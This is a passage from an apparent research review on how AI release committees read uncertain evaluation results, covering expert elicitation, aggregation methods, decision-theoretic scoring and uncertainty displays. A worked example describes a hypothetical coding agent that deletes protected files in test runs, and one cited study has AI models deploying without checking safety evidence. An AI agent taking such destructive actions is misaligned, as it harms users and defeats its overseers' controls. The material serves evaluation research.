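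The estimates ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%. A leader of the CIA team that had followed the trail said 95%, many others said around 80%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. They all had the same intelligence. Morell told the president that people who had spent recent years successfully tracking al-Qaeda tended to be confident, while those who remembered the agency's mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons were more cautious. He thought the circumstantial case on Iraq had been stronger than this one.

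According to the journalist Mark Bowden, Obama cut the discussion short by saying, "This is fifty-fifty." Obama later complained that the officials had offered "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". His advisers were also split. Vice President Joe Biden wanted to wait for better evidence, while CIA director Leon Panetta favoured the raid. Michael Leiter, whose counterterrorism centre had produced some of the lowest estimates, pointed out that even 40% was far better than anything the government had had in ten years.

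Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the discussion confused likelihood with confidence. Likelihood is the probability that bin Laden is there, and confidence, in the sense they find most useful, is how far that probability might move if new information arrived. Someone can be 60% sure when next week's photographs might change that estimate, or 60% sure when there is nothing more to find out. The difference doesn't affect a choice that has to be made now, but it does affect the choice of whether to wait.

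"Fifty-fifty" sounds like an admission of doubt, but it is also a probability, and a lower one than most of the advisers had given. The plain average of their estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. A single figure like this is enough for an immediate choice, as it is with an uncertain failure rate. Friedman and Zeckhauser, though, would give more weight to the more credible estimates.

Whether the gap between 50% and 69% matters depends on the stakes. If raiding the wrong house would have done as much harm as a successful raid did good, the raid was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 50%, and Obama's figure was exactly 50%. If it would have done a quarter as much harm, the threshold was 20%, and even the most sceptical analyst's estimate was high enough. In that case, the advisers could have stopped arguing about the odds. Waiting was also risky, since each week made a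 leak more likely. Obama ordered the raid and bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show that the 95% estimate was the best one.

Anthropic's August rating raises the same difficulty. Suppose the company is 99% sure that its safety argument is sound. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. The overall chance is then about 0.02%. If incidents lower the company's confidence in the argument to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 0.11%, more than five times as high, even though the main estimate of 1 in 10,000 has not changed. Greater uncertainty can therefore be a good reason to raise a rating.

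But a reader who sees only the word "low", or the figure 0.11%, can't tell this case from one in which the staff are firmly convinced that the chance is 0.11%. Checking the safety argument before release would be worth doing in the first case but would achieve little in the second. Anthropic has sometimes reported its confidence separately from its risk rating. It did so in the 2025 practice report, and its February *Risk Report* (2026) described the danger of new kinds of biological or chemical weapon as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

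### Five estimates, one answer

When several experts give numbers, the method used to combine them can decide the outcome. Suppose five staff members estimate the chance that a release will lead to a serious incident within a year. Their estimates are 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 40%, and the company's limit is 5%.

| Method | Combined estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | Withhold |
| Median (the middle value) | 2% | Release |
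| Average of the log odds | 4.1% | Release |

The average is right if each of the five is equally likely to have understood the situation. The pessimist's 40% then has a weight of one-fifth and contributes 8 of the 10 percentage points. The median protects better against someone who has misread the question or typed 40 instead of 4, but it would stay at 2% even if the pessimist said 99%. The third method converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), averages the results and converts back, so the extreme estimate affects the result without dominating it.

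No formula can replace asking the fifth person why they said 40%. They may have misunderstood, as Anthropic concluded about some of the 16 staff it surveyed on Opus 4.6. Or they may have read a transcript that the other four haven't seen, in which case those four should probably change their estimates.

Combining estimates also requires knowing how much of the evidence the experts share. Suppose three people each lowered their estimate from 10% to 5%. If they all read the same test report, they have one piece of evidence between them, and the combined estimate should stay at 5%. If each ran an independent test, there are three pieces of evidence. Each test multiplied the odds by about 0.47 (from 1:9 to 1:19), so together the three tests multiply the original odds by about 0.11, which gives a probability of 1.2%. With a limit of 2%, the same three answers would lead to opposite decisions in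 the two cases.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* why an average of forecasts should usually be moved further from 50%. One reason is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. This adjustment worked well in forecasting tournaments, where thousands of people did their own research. It would be risky inside an AI company, where the experts have mostly read the same system card draft and discussed it with each other, so ten colleagues who all say 1% may be little more informative than one.

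Disagreement is a reason to test more if the estimates fall on both sides of the limit and a test could bring them together. Suppose one engineer believes that an agent fails on 1% of runs, another believes 9%, and the limit is 4%. The chance of three or fewer failures in 100 runs is 98% if the first engineer is right, but only about 2% if the second is. Those runs would take an afternoon and would very probably settle the disagreement.

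If the limit were 20%, they could release the agent without settling the argument. If they disagree about whether the model behaves well only because it recognises tests, another hundred runs of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement. Sometimes they disagree only about what counts as a serious incident, which they can discover in a few minutes by writing down a definition.

### From a test score to a probability of harm

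A model's score on a hacking test measures its ability, not the probability that anyone will be hacked, so someone has to judge how much that ability would help a real attacker. In structured expert judgement, researchers ask a group of specialists the same precisely worded questions, collect a number and usually a range from each, and combine the answers by a stated rule.

In a pilot study for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked experts to look at hacking tasks from Cybench, a public test, and estimate how likely an attack would be to succeed with help from an AI model able to solve them. Later that year, Barrett, Murray and colleagues extended the approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, building nine risk models for different kinds of attack. Each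 risk model breaks the danger into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts estimated how these quantities change with an AI model's test scores in a Delphi study, where participants see the group's answers and can revise their own. A computer then drew values at random from the estimates many thousands of times, producing a distribution of possible harm that preserved the experts' uncertainty.

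Such a simulation can still make the spread too narrow. Suppose one expert thinks AI multiplies each of three factors by 1.2, and another thinks it doubles each of them. The first expert then expects harm to rise 1.7-fold overall, and the second eightfold. A simulation that draws each factor separately would usually mix the two views, and would produce a 1.7-fold or eightfold rise only a quarter of the time. Barrett and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, which is cheap and fast. But simulated experts that run on the same model have learned from the same data, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

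*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) gives the clearest figures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, the chance would rise from about 3% to 14%. With strong safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA, the median fell back to 0.4% a year.

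These numbers are more useful to a decision-maker than "low" because they link a test result to a harm and estimate the effect of the safeguards. But they are medians of answers that differed widely, and for rare events a few high answers can raise the average far above the median, as the 40% did in the invented example. Most of the specialists were also wrong about the one part of the forecast that could be checked. They expected no model to reach that test score before 2030, but testing soon showed that OpenAI's o3 already had.

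## How can the reading of release decision-makers be studied?

None of the experiments on misread averages, intervals and rare failures selected participants for their role in approving AI releases. A few studies have examined people who produce or use AI evaluations, but none appears to have given release committee members a set of results and measured what they concluded.

### What direct evidence exists

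The closest study is a pilot in which Murray and colleagues asked experts how much a model's hacking ability would help criminals create malware. The participants included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The researchers told the experts that the criminals had a 25% chance of success without AI, then showed them the hardest task an imagined model could solve.

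Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two who had misread the question. On the second-hardest of the five tasks, the three remaining experts in one group ended with estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other group both said 33%. The first group thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills, and the second thought real malware work was much messier than a self-contained puzzle. They disagreed about what the test measured, and an error bar on the score would not have settled that. The study had no correct answers to compare the estimates with, didn't vary the spread of the results, and didn't ask anyone to decide on a release.

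The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* comes closer to showing how a result changes people's minds. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted the outcome of a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They received both at once, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the trial. Greater agreement also doesn't show that their estimates became more accurate.

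Other researchers have interviewed or surveyed people who work with evaluations. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models. One, a data scientist at a small content-moderation company, reported an F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy, so that colleagues would have "one number that can be understood". *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies linked to a startup accelerator and found that seven had no explicit evaluation criteria. Both studies cover ordinary product teams, whose decisions carry much lower stakes than a frontier release.

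Dreslin and Baweja planned to interview analysts about how they interpret uncertainty in AI output, but had not done so when they published *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025). In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed tests of whether a decision-maker can explain a safety argument, reason with it, challenge it, make predictions from it and revise it. They worked through the method for a fictional robotics company, but had not yet tried the tests on a decision-maker.

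### Scoring a reader against a benchmark

To measure how badly someone reads a report, researchers need to compare that person's decisions with those of a benchmark reader, an idealised decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the evidence shown. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) show how to calculate the benchmark in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. They developed the method for charts, but it works for any report if the researchers know how the evidence arose and what each outcome is worth.

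Suppose 30% of the models a committee reviews are dangerous. Releasing a safe model scores 1 point, releasing a dangerous one loses 4, and withholding a model scores 0. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 100 models.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Points from releasing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 14 | −82 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 56 | +32 |
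| All models | 30 | 70 | −50 |

Without the test, the best choice is to withhold every model, which earns 0. With the test, the benchmark reader releases the 62 unflagged models and earns 32 points, or 0.32 per case. The test is therefore worth 0.32 per case. The share of this value that a real reader captures is

(reader's score − best score without the test) / (benchmark reader's score − best score without the test)

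so someone who earns 0.16 per case captures half of it. A committee that always knew the truth would earn 0.70, but the missing 0.38 comes from the test's mistakes and shouldn't count against the reader.

Counting how often the reader turned out to be right is simpler, but it can mislead, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains. Someone who releases all 100 models is right in 70 cases and someone who withholds them all is right in only 30, yet releasing them all loses half a point per case and withholding them all loses nothing. Counting right answers also builds outcome bias into the score, because it counts releasing the six dangerous models among the 62 unflagged ones as mistakes, even though releasing them was the best choice on the evidence available.

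A fair score also requires that the reader had enough information to find the best choice. Suppose the researchers never say that 30% of models are dangerous, and a participant assumes that only 5% are. Under that assumption, a flagged model has a 17% chance of being dangerous. At these stakes, release is the better choice when the chance is below 20%, so releasing the flagged model would be sensible. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to have found flaws in people's choices. Only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the right choice in at least one version of the experiment.

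### Wrong belief or wrong choice?

Two readers can both earn 0.16 by releasing half of the unflagged models and nothing else, but for different reasons. An inattentive reader overlooks the test result in a random half of the reports, gives those models a 30% chance of being dangerous, and withholds them because 30% is above the 20% limit. This reader handles the other half correctly. A timid reader correctly gives every unflagged model a 10% chance of being dangerous and every flagged one 63%, but still withholds half of the unflagged models.

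Wu and colleagues separate such cases by calculating a calibrated score, which is the score an ideal decision-maker would get after seeing only the reader's answers and learning how often each answer went with a dangerous model. The belief loss is the benchmark minus the calibrated score, and the optimisation loss is the calibrated score minus the reader's own score. Both losses are shares of the value of the test.

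| | Inattentive reader | Timid reader |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's own score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Calibrated score from stated probabilities | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Belief loss | 50% | 0% |
| Optimisation loss | 0% | 50% |

An experiment should ask for probabilities as well as yes-or-no choices. If the researchers recorded only the choices, the two readers would look identical, and both would appear to have a belief loss of 50%.

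Optimisation loss can include some errors of belief. Suppose a reader gives every unflagged model a 30% chance of being dangerous and every flagged one 80%, withholds them all, and earns 0. The calibrated score is still 0.32, because the two answers perfectly separate flagged from unflagged models, so the method counts the entire loss as optimisation loss. But withholding an unflagged model is the right choice for someone who believes it has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Researchers can detect such cases by checking whether each choice fits the reader's own stated probability.

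Hullman, Kale and Hartline divide the process into four steps, each of which can go wrong. The examples and checks below apply their steps to a release decision.

| Source of loss | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | Assumes 5% of models are dangerous when the instructions gave 30% | Ask for a probability before showing the report |
| Taking in the report | Doesn't notice that the test flagged the model | Ask what the report showed |
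| Updating | Notices the flag but moves only from 30% to 35% | Compare the probabilities before and after |
| Choosing | Believes 10% but withholds when the limit is 20% | Compare the choice with the stated probability |

A participant who misunderstood the instructions could make any of these errors, so the researchers also need to check that people understood the task.

### An experiment with simulated reports

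A feasible experiment would use invented models, so that the researchers know which ones are dangerous. Suppose 30% of the models are dangerous. Dangerous models fail in 12% of runs and safe ones in 4%. A computer picks a model at random, simulates either 100 or 400 independent runs and puts the result in a report. Participants know all of these figures but not whether their model is dangerous. The payoffs are the same as before, so the benchmark reader releases a model if its chance of being dangerous is below 20%.

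| Failure rate in the report | Chance that the model is dangerous, 100 runs | Chance that the model is dangerous, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8%, release | Less than 0.1%, release |
| 7% | 22%, withhold | 8%, release |
| 8% | 48%, withhold | 91%, withhold |

A measured rate of 7% should lead to opposite decisions depending on the size of the test. This result is more consistent with a true rate of 4% than 12%, but 100 runs are too few to lower the chance of danger from 30% to below 20%. Someone who ignores the precision of the measurement would give similar answers in both columns.

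Each participant would give a probability that the model is dangerous, read the report, give a new probability and choose whether to release. Vivalt and Coville also recorded beliefs before and after showing results, but in this study the researchers would set the starting belief. The researchers would randomly vary the average, the number of runs, the format and the stakes. They would also show the reports in random order, because Murray's tasks became steadily harder and some participants therefore felt drawn to raise their estimates with each new task.

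Researchers can vary the stakes to separate what participants believe from what they choose. If releasing a dangerous model loses a participant 19 points instead of 4, the limit falls from 20% to 5%. The participant should now withhold the model with 28 failures in 400 runs, even though its chance of being dangerous is still 8%. A participant who gives a higher probability when the stakes rise is letting the consequences affect their reading of the evidence.

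One of the formats should show only the average, because many real reports do. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers include any statistics. Readers who see only an average have less information, so their decisions should be judged against a separate benchmark. In an invented example from Wu and colleagues, people use a weather forecast to decide whether to salt a car park. The expected temperature is always 5°C and only the uncertainty around it changes, so a forecast that gives just the average doesn't help them decide, and any poor results would be because of the format.

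Researchers should set payments so that participants earn more by reading the reports and answering honestly. In the weather example, a perfect reader would earn 94.3 cents per decision with the full forecast and 92 cents without it, so the incentive to read it is small. For probabilities, a common method is to deduct the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe. People then expect to lose the least by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes the probability of danger is 22% expects to lose 0.172 by answering 22%, 0.186 by answering 10% and 0.25 by answering 50%.

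Paying participants a few dollars can't reproduce the pressure of a billion-dollar launch. The researchers could tell some participants that the company has already announced a release date, but everyone would know that their answers had no real consequences. The experiment can show which reports people misread even under calm conditions, but not how often they misread them in an actual release meeting.

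Catastrophic risk is harder to study because nobody knows what share of real models would cause a catastrophe or how strongly a test result predicts one. Researchers can invent these figures, but then they test how well people reason from given numbers, not whether people would choose the right numbers themselves. Researchers can still check whether experts' own estimates are consistent. For example, if two reports differ only in the number of clean runs, an expert should not rate the risk higher for the report with more of them.

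### Too few readers

Few people approve frontier releases, and not all of them would agree to take part in a study. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that even experts who know both AI development and a particular field of risk are very rare.

Having each person read many reports helps. Suppose a new format changes people's stated probabilities by 5 points on average. The effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each answer also contains random error with a standard deviation of 15. If everyone reads m reports in each format, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change is about

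7.85 × (6² + 2 × 15²/m) / 5²

If each person reads one report in each format, the researchers need about 150 people. If each person reads ten in each format, they need fewer than 30, and the session takes an hour at three minutes per report. Adding more reports can't reduce the number of people much below a dozen, because the format affects different people differently. Evaluation staff face the same limit when they rerun a small set of tasks.

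Researchers could give the same reports to several hundred data scientists, as Vivalt and Coville did with online workers. If 25 release staff made similar errors, this would be some reason to apply findings from the larger group to release staff, although 25 people are too few to rule out moderate differences between the groups.

Group discussion further reduces the amount of independent evidence. By the end of Murray's workshop, the five complete sets of answers came from only two discussions. The researchers had also recorded everyone's estimates beforehand, which shows how much the estimates changed. On the easiest task, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also recommends that experts estimate alone, discuss, and then revise. An experiment on committees could follow the same order, but it would have to count each committee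 as one unit when measuring the effect of discussion.

The shortage of participants is a reason to consider using AI models instead. At the risk-modelling workshop, some people found it promising that simulated experts' estimates can correlate highly with those of human experts, while others worried about the lack of evidence that the method is valid. A high correlation doesn't show that the models make the same errors as people, because simulated estimates that were always 10 points below the human ones would still correlate perfectly with them. Checking that a model makes the same mistakes as release staff would require data from release staff, which researchers lack.

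*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) put four AI models in the decision-maker's position. The models faced invented deployment decisions and could choose to look at safety evidence first, often with a penalty for looking. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and stopping earned 0. If every problem leads to a failure, the evidence is worth 15 points compared with deploying without looking when the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 points when it is 70%. Raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased how often the models looked by at most 21 percentage points. They responded much more strongly to the severity of the problem and the penalty for looking.

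These results matter for companies that let AI agents make such decisions, but they can't replace results from people. Claude Opus 4.8 looked at the evidence in 96% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 48%, so the answer would depend on which model the researchers chose. None of the models had a career, colleagues or past launches to think about. The experiment also tested whether the models sought evidence, not how they read a spread of results. Researchers could still use AI models to find confusing instructions before taking up the time of human experts, who are scarce.

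### Learning from real decisions

An experiment measures errors more directly than any other method, but it can't show what a company's reports look like, who reads them or what people discuss before a vote. Other methods can show some of this.

| Method | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with simulated reports | Which features of a report cause errors, and how large the errors are | Artificial stakes |
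| Interviews | What people want from results and how they explain their decisions | People may not know, or may not admit, what influenced them |
| Think-aloud sessions | What a reader notices, in what order, and what they ask about | Speaking may change how they read, and each session takes a long time |
| Audits of past decisions | What evidence a company had and what it did | Nobody knows what would have happened otherwise |
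| Field experiments | How a change in the report affects real decisions | Few releases, and ethical limits |

Interview questions about a particular event are likely to be more useful than questions about general habits. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use model rankings, asks them to describe the last time they chose a model and whether they have ever picked a lower-ranked one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) asks people who deploy AI how their evaluations led them to decide that a model was ready. The interview guide for *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks interviewees what they are trying to decide when they look at results. A release committee could answer all of these questions. But people can be wrong about what influences their judgement, as Baron and Hershey's students were about the influence of outcomes.

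In a think-aloud session, a committee member would describe their thoughts while reading a real or simulated report. This could show, for example, whether a member who reads that there were 500 runs asks how many tasks they covered. One of van der Maden's interviewees described similar sessions with users of a car's voice system. The engineers watching took the system's odd behavior for a bug, while the user was delighted and thought it had worked. A satisfaction survey would have missed this difference in how they interpreted the behavior.

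Audits examine decisions with real stakes and can reveal things that no laboratory experiment would. The Challenger commission, for example, found that senior NASA officials hadn't known about the engineers' original recommendation. But auditors usually know the outcome of the decision, so they are prone to outcome bias. They could reduce it by judging the original documents with the outcome removed. Auditors also learn little about refused releases, because nobody will find out what a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use. An outside audit such as *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* can compare published results with published conclusions, but not with what the decision-makers read.

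A field experiment would randomly vary what real decision-makers see. Giving a committee a misleading report would be wrong, but *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) avoided a similar problem in university admissions. When two models disagree about an applicant, the score a reader sees depends on which model the university uses, so the researchers could vary the scores without inventing an unfavourable one. A company could do something similar when two sound methods summarise the same test differently. Each committee member would see one summary at random and record a probability, and everyone would see both before voting. With only a few major releases a year, collecting enough decisions would take a long time.

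All of these methods except the experiment with invented models depend on access to confidential material. Even interviews can be hard to publish. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of how evaluators think results should be reported, left out two of its ten interviews because they were off the record and the researchers couldn't confirm the attributions in time. Only one of the other eight interviewees worked at a "scaling lab", a company that builds frontier models. So few people hold these jobs that colleagues may recognise an anonymous participant from a job title alone.

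Simulated reports avoid exposing secret test results, but participants might still worry that poor scores would reach their employer. An outside team could keep individual scores private and publish only group results. The company should agree to publication before anyone sees the data, since otherwise it might release the findings only if its staff did well.

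## Which ways of presenting results lead to better decisions?

Researchers have compared ways of displaying uncertainty mostly in everyday decisions, such as when to leave for a bus. In the better experiments, researchers pay participants according to their choices and can calculate the best choice exactly. None of the experiments described here tested people who decide on releases or used AI safety results.

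### Dots that readers can count

A bus app usually gives one arrival time, such as 10 minutes. In *When(ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed a small chart, the quantile dotplot, that also shows how early or late the bus might be. A computer divides the forecast into equally likely parts and draws one dot for each along a time axis, stacking dots that fall close together. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. A traveller willing to miss one bus in ten can count two dots from the left and reach the stop by the time the second dot marks.

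In one study, 541 people, most of whom already used a bus app, estimated probabilities such as the chance that a bus would come within 10 minutes. Each person used four displays, including 20 dots, 100 dots and a density curve (a smooth hill whose area represents probability). Estimates from 20 dots typically scattered by about 11 percentage points and were about 1.15 times as precise as those from the curve. Estimates from 100 dots were no better than those from the curve, perhaps because people stopped counting and judged the area instead. More confident people tended to make smaller errors only with 20 dots.

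*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such displays also improve decisions. In each of about 40 rounds, 408 online workers chose when to go to the bus stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins a minute watching television at home and 14 a minute at brunch with friends, but lost 14 a minute at the stop. They learned after each choice whether they had caught the bus, and their coins became a cash bonus.

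Each participant used one of ten displays. By the last round, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time (95% interval 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent. People who saw a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment did nearly as well.

Wu and colleagues later calculated that someone who never looked at the display and always went to the stop at the same well-chosen time would get 90% to 96% of the maximum payoff, depending on the scenario. The 97% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but a gain of 5 points is large because perfect choices are only 4 to 10 points better than this fixed strategy.

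The reanalysis also weakens the case for dots. Fernandes and colleagues ranked the displays by performance in the last round, after people had practised. Across all rounds, 50 dots ranked fourth in two scenarios and eighth in the third, while a one-sentence text display ranked first in all three. Wu and colleagues used a different statistical model and could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs, so it is unclear which display is best.

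Performance over all rounds is probably the better guide for a release committee. The bus riders got feedback within seconds and could learn to use their display, but a committee has few such chances. Its members may also need an unfamiliar chart explained. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people found a dot display fuzzier than a density curve. In a second pilot, which explained the dots first, people found them more concrete than the curve.

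Dots can't easily show rare events. With 20 dots, the smallest chance a plot can show is 5%. Showing a 1-in-1,000 chance would take 1,000 dots, and in the first experiment even 100 dots worked no better than a curve.

### Stating the probability

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) studied how stated probabilities affect weather decisions. As Kay and colleagues describe the experiment, people used a virtual budget to decide whether to salt roads. Salting a road cost money, as did failing to salt one that needed it. People who saw probabilities along with a single forecast made better decisions than people who saw only the forecast. They also did better than people who received advice on the best choice, calculated from the costs and benefits.

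Kay and colleagues attribute this to a loss of trust. Suppose salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is at least 20%. On nights with a 20% chance, following the advice to salt will look like a waste of money four times out of five. People who don't see the probability have no reason to expect this, so they may start to ignore the advice. Evaluation staff who send only a recommendation to withhold a model could lose credibility in the same way, so they should include the probability behind it.

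Some evidence also comes from decisions people make with AI help. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), information about the uncertainty of an AI's predictions improved people's decisions. The experiments used three datasets, one of them about credit.

But the choice of probability can matter. The text displays in the bus experiment gave a time and the chance that the bus would come then or later. By the last round, the 60% and 99% versions worked nearly as well as the display with 20 dots, while the 85% version was little better than no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that no single probability suits every trade-off between waiting longer and missing the bus. A traveller going to an important meeting may need to be 99% sure of catching the bus, while 85% may be enough for lunch with friends. The reanalysis ranked the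 85% version first in one scenario, so it may not perform poorly in general.

The statement "we are 95% confident that the failure rate is below 6%" has the same limitation. A company whose limit is 6% can use it directly, but it is much less useful if the limit is 4%. The staff could instead give the probability that the rate exceeds the company's own limit, and do the same for one or two other limits in case the decision-maker disagrees with the official one.

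### Animated outcomes and readers who ignore the spread

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) gave the name "hypothetical outcome plots" to animations that show one possible outcome at a time. In a comparison of a new AI model with another, each frame might show one random score from each model. The viewer could estimate how often the new model does better by counting the frames in which it scores higher. According to Kay and colleagues, people in the 2015 study estimated probabilities more accurately on some tasks from animations than from error bars.

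Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, cite that study and a 2018 follow-up led by Kale in support of animations, but their own results were less encouraging. They showed 622 online workers the predicted scores of a fantasy sports team with and without a new player. Participants estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for the player, with an award of $3.17 million if the team won. The team had a 50% chance of winning without the player, who was worth the price only if he raised that chance to at least 81.5%.

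Each participant used one of four displays, with the average marked in half the rounds. The table shows how far off the estimates typically were when the averages were not marked.

| Display | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 20 dots | 8.6 percentage points |
| Density curve | 12.4 percentage points |
| Animation | 14.0 percentage points |
| 95% interval | 14.8 percentage points |

Viewers of the animation could make the estimate by counting how often the two scores changed order, but only 19 of the 121 users who gave a usable description of their method did so. Counting also takes time, and someone who watches eight frames can estimate a probability only to the nearest eighth. Animations are especially unsuitable for showing rare failures. If each frame showed one run of a model with a 3% failure rate, a viewer who watched eight frames would have a 78% chance of seeing no failures.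 The same sampling error misleads testers who try a model a few dozen times.

Most participants judged by the distance between the two sets of scores. Of the 442 who described their method clearly enough to classify, 62% mentioned only this distance, and 8% said they compared it with the spread. These are participants' own accounts, but the errors in participants' estimates fit the same explanation.

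Distance was a poor guide because the researchers used both narrow and wide spreads on the same axis. With the narrow spread, a player who improved the team's score 95% of the time moved the average by about 8.2 points. With the wide spread, a player who did so only 72% of the time moved it by about 8.7 points, so anyone judging by distance would have rated the weaker player slightly higher. The correct choice was to buy once the chance of winning reached 81.5%. Participants' threshold was close to that when the spread was narrow, but when it was wide they bought too readily, typically once the chance reached about 72%.

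A chart of two AI models' average scores can lead readers to make the same mistake. Removing the markers for the averages would not help much, because the markers had only small effects and people judged by distance even without them. Staff could state the chance that the new model does better on a randomly chosen task, so that readers don't have to work it out from the chart.

### Better estimates without better choices

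In the sports experiment, people made the most accurate estimates with dots, but not always the best decisions. Density curves without marked averages seemed to support the best decisions at both levels of spread. Many people who estimated badly still made good decisions.

Kale and colleagues suggest that people may use different shortcuts to estimate a probability and to act on it, and note that only the decisions affected participants' pay. Wu and colleagues focus on the question, which asked how often the team would beat its score without the player, although the decision depended on the chance of winning the award. When the player was just worth the price, these probabilities were about 74% and 81.5%, respectively. In the reanalysis, the estimates contained much of the relevant information, although participants struggled to express it as the number requested. Their decisions were close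 to the best possible.

In the bus experiment, too, most displays conveyed a good share of the available information, and much of the loss came from how people used it. People who saw intervals had the most trouble using what they had learned to make a good choice. This matters for AI reports because they usually show a score's uncertainty as an interval.

An AI company that compares report formats should ask readers to estimate the probability on which the decision depends. If the company's limit is a 5% failure rate, it should ask committee members how likely the model's failure rate is to be above 5%. If it asks how likely the model is to be safer than its predecessor, they could answer accurately without knowing whether the model is likely to meet the limit.

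### One result in four forms

Suppose staff test a coding agent on 40 tasks, five times each, and it deletes a protected file in 6 of the 200 runs. All six failures come from three tasks that involve cleaning up a database, with three failures on one task, two on another and one on the third. Staff could report this result in four ways.

| Form | What the report says | What the reader can see | What the reader can miss |
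|---|---|---|---|
| Average alone | 3% failure rate | The best single estimate | The size of the test and the pattern of failures |
| Average with interval | 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 9% | How far the true rate could be from 3% | Which tasks caused the failures |
| Failures by task | 3, 2 and 1 failures on three database tasks, none on the other 37 | Where a safeguard might help | How little five clean runs show about any one task |
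| Expected failures per million uses | About 30,000, with a range of 10,000 to 90,000 | The scale of the possible damage | The assumption that users' tasks resemble the test |

If the company's limit is 5%, a reader who sees only the average might approve the model without realising that the test is too small to rule out a higher rate.

The interval corrects this only if staff calculate it properly. Treating the 200 runs as independent gives about 1.4% to 6.4%. Allowing for repeated runs of the same tasks gives roughly 1% to 9%. With a limit of 7%, only the first interval would rule out an unacceptable rate, but both would look equally authoritative on a slide.

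A dot display would have the same problem. Suppose it has 20 dots, each showing an equally likely value of the agent's true failure rate, calculated from a uniform prior. If staff treat the runs as independent, two dots lie above 5%. If they roughly adjust for the repeated tasks, five or six do. Readers can easily count the dots in both cases, but the first display makes the agent look safer than the evidence justifies.

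The list of failures by task helps most in this example because it suggests a third option besides releasing the agent as it is or withholding it. The company could release it but require the user's permission before any database clean-up. The failures are unlikely to have clustered by chance, because if all 40 tasks were equally risky, six failures would fall on three or fewer tasks only about once in 1,900 tests. But staff noticed that these tasks all involved databases only after seeing the results, so they should check the explanation on new database tasks.

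This form can also make the other tasks look safer than they are. With 95% confidence, five clean runs of one task rule out only failure rates above about 45% on that task. The 37 clean tasks together are much better evidence, if they resemble the other tasks users will give the agent.

Stating results as expected failures per million uses makes them easiest to compare with the company's capacity to repair damage. A committee that would accept a 3% failure rate might hesitate at 30,000 deleted files per million uses. But this figure depends heavily on which tasks users give the agent. Database clean-ups make up 7.5% of the test, and the agent fails on 40% of them. Assuming it never fails on anything else, the company should expect about 3,000 failures per million uses when clean-ups make up 0.75% of real use, and about 120,000 when they make up 30%. The higher figure is outside the reported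 range.

A short report could give the failures by task, the expected number of failures and the assumptions behind that number. Nobody appears to have tested whether release committees make better decisions with such a report than with the average and its interval.

### Do the new reporting formats help?

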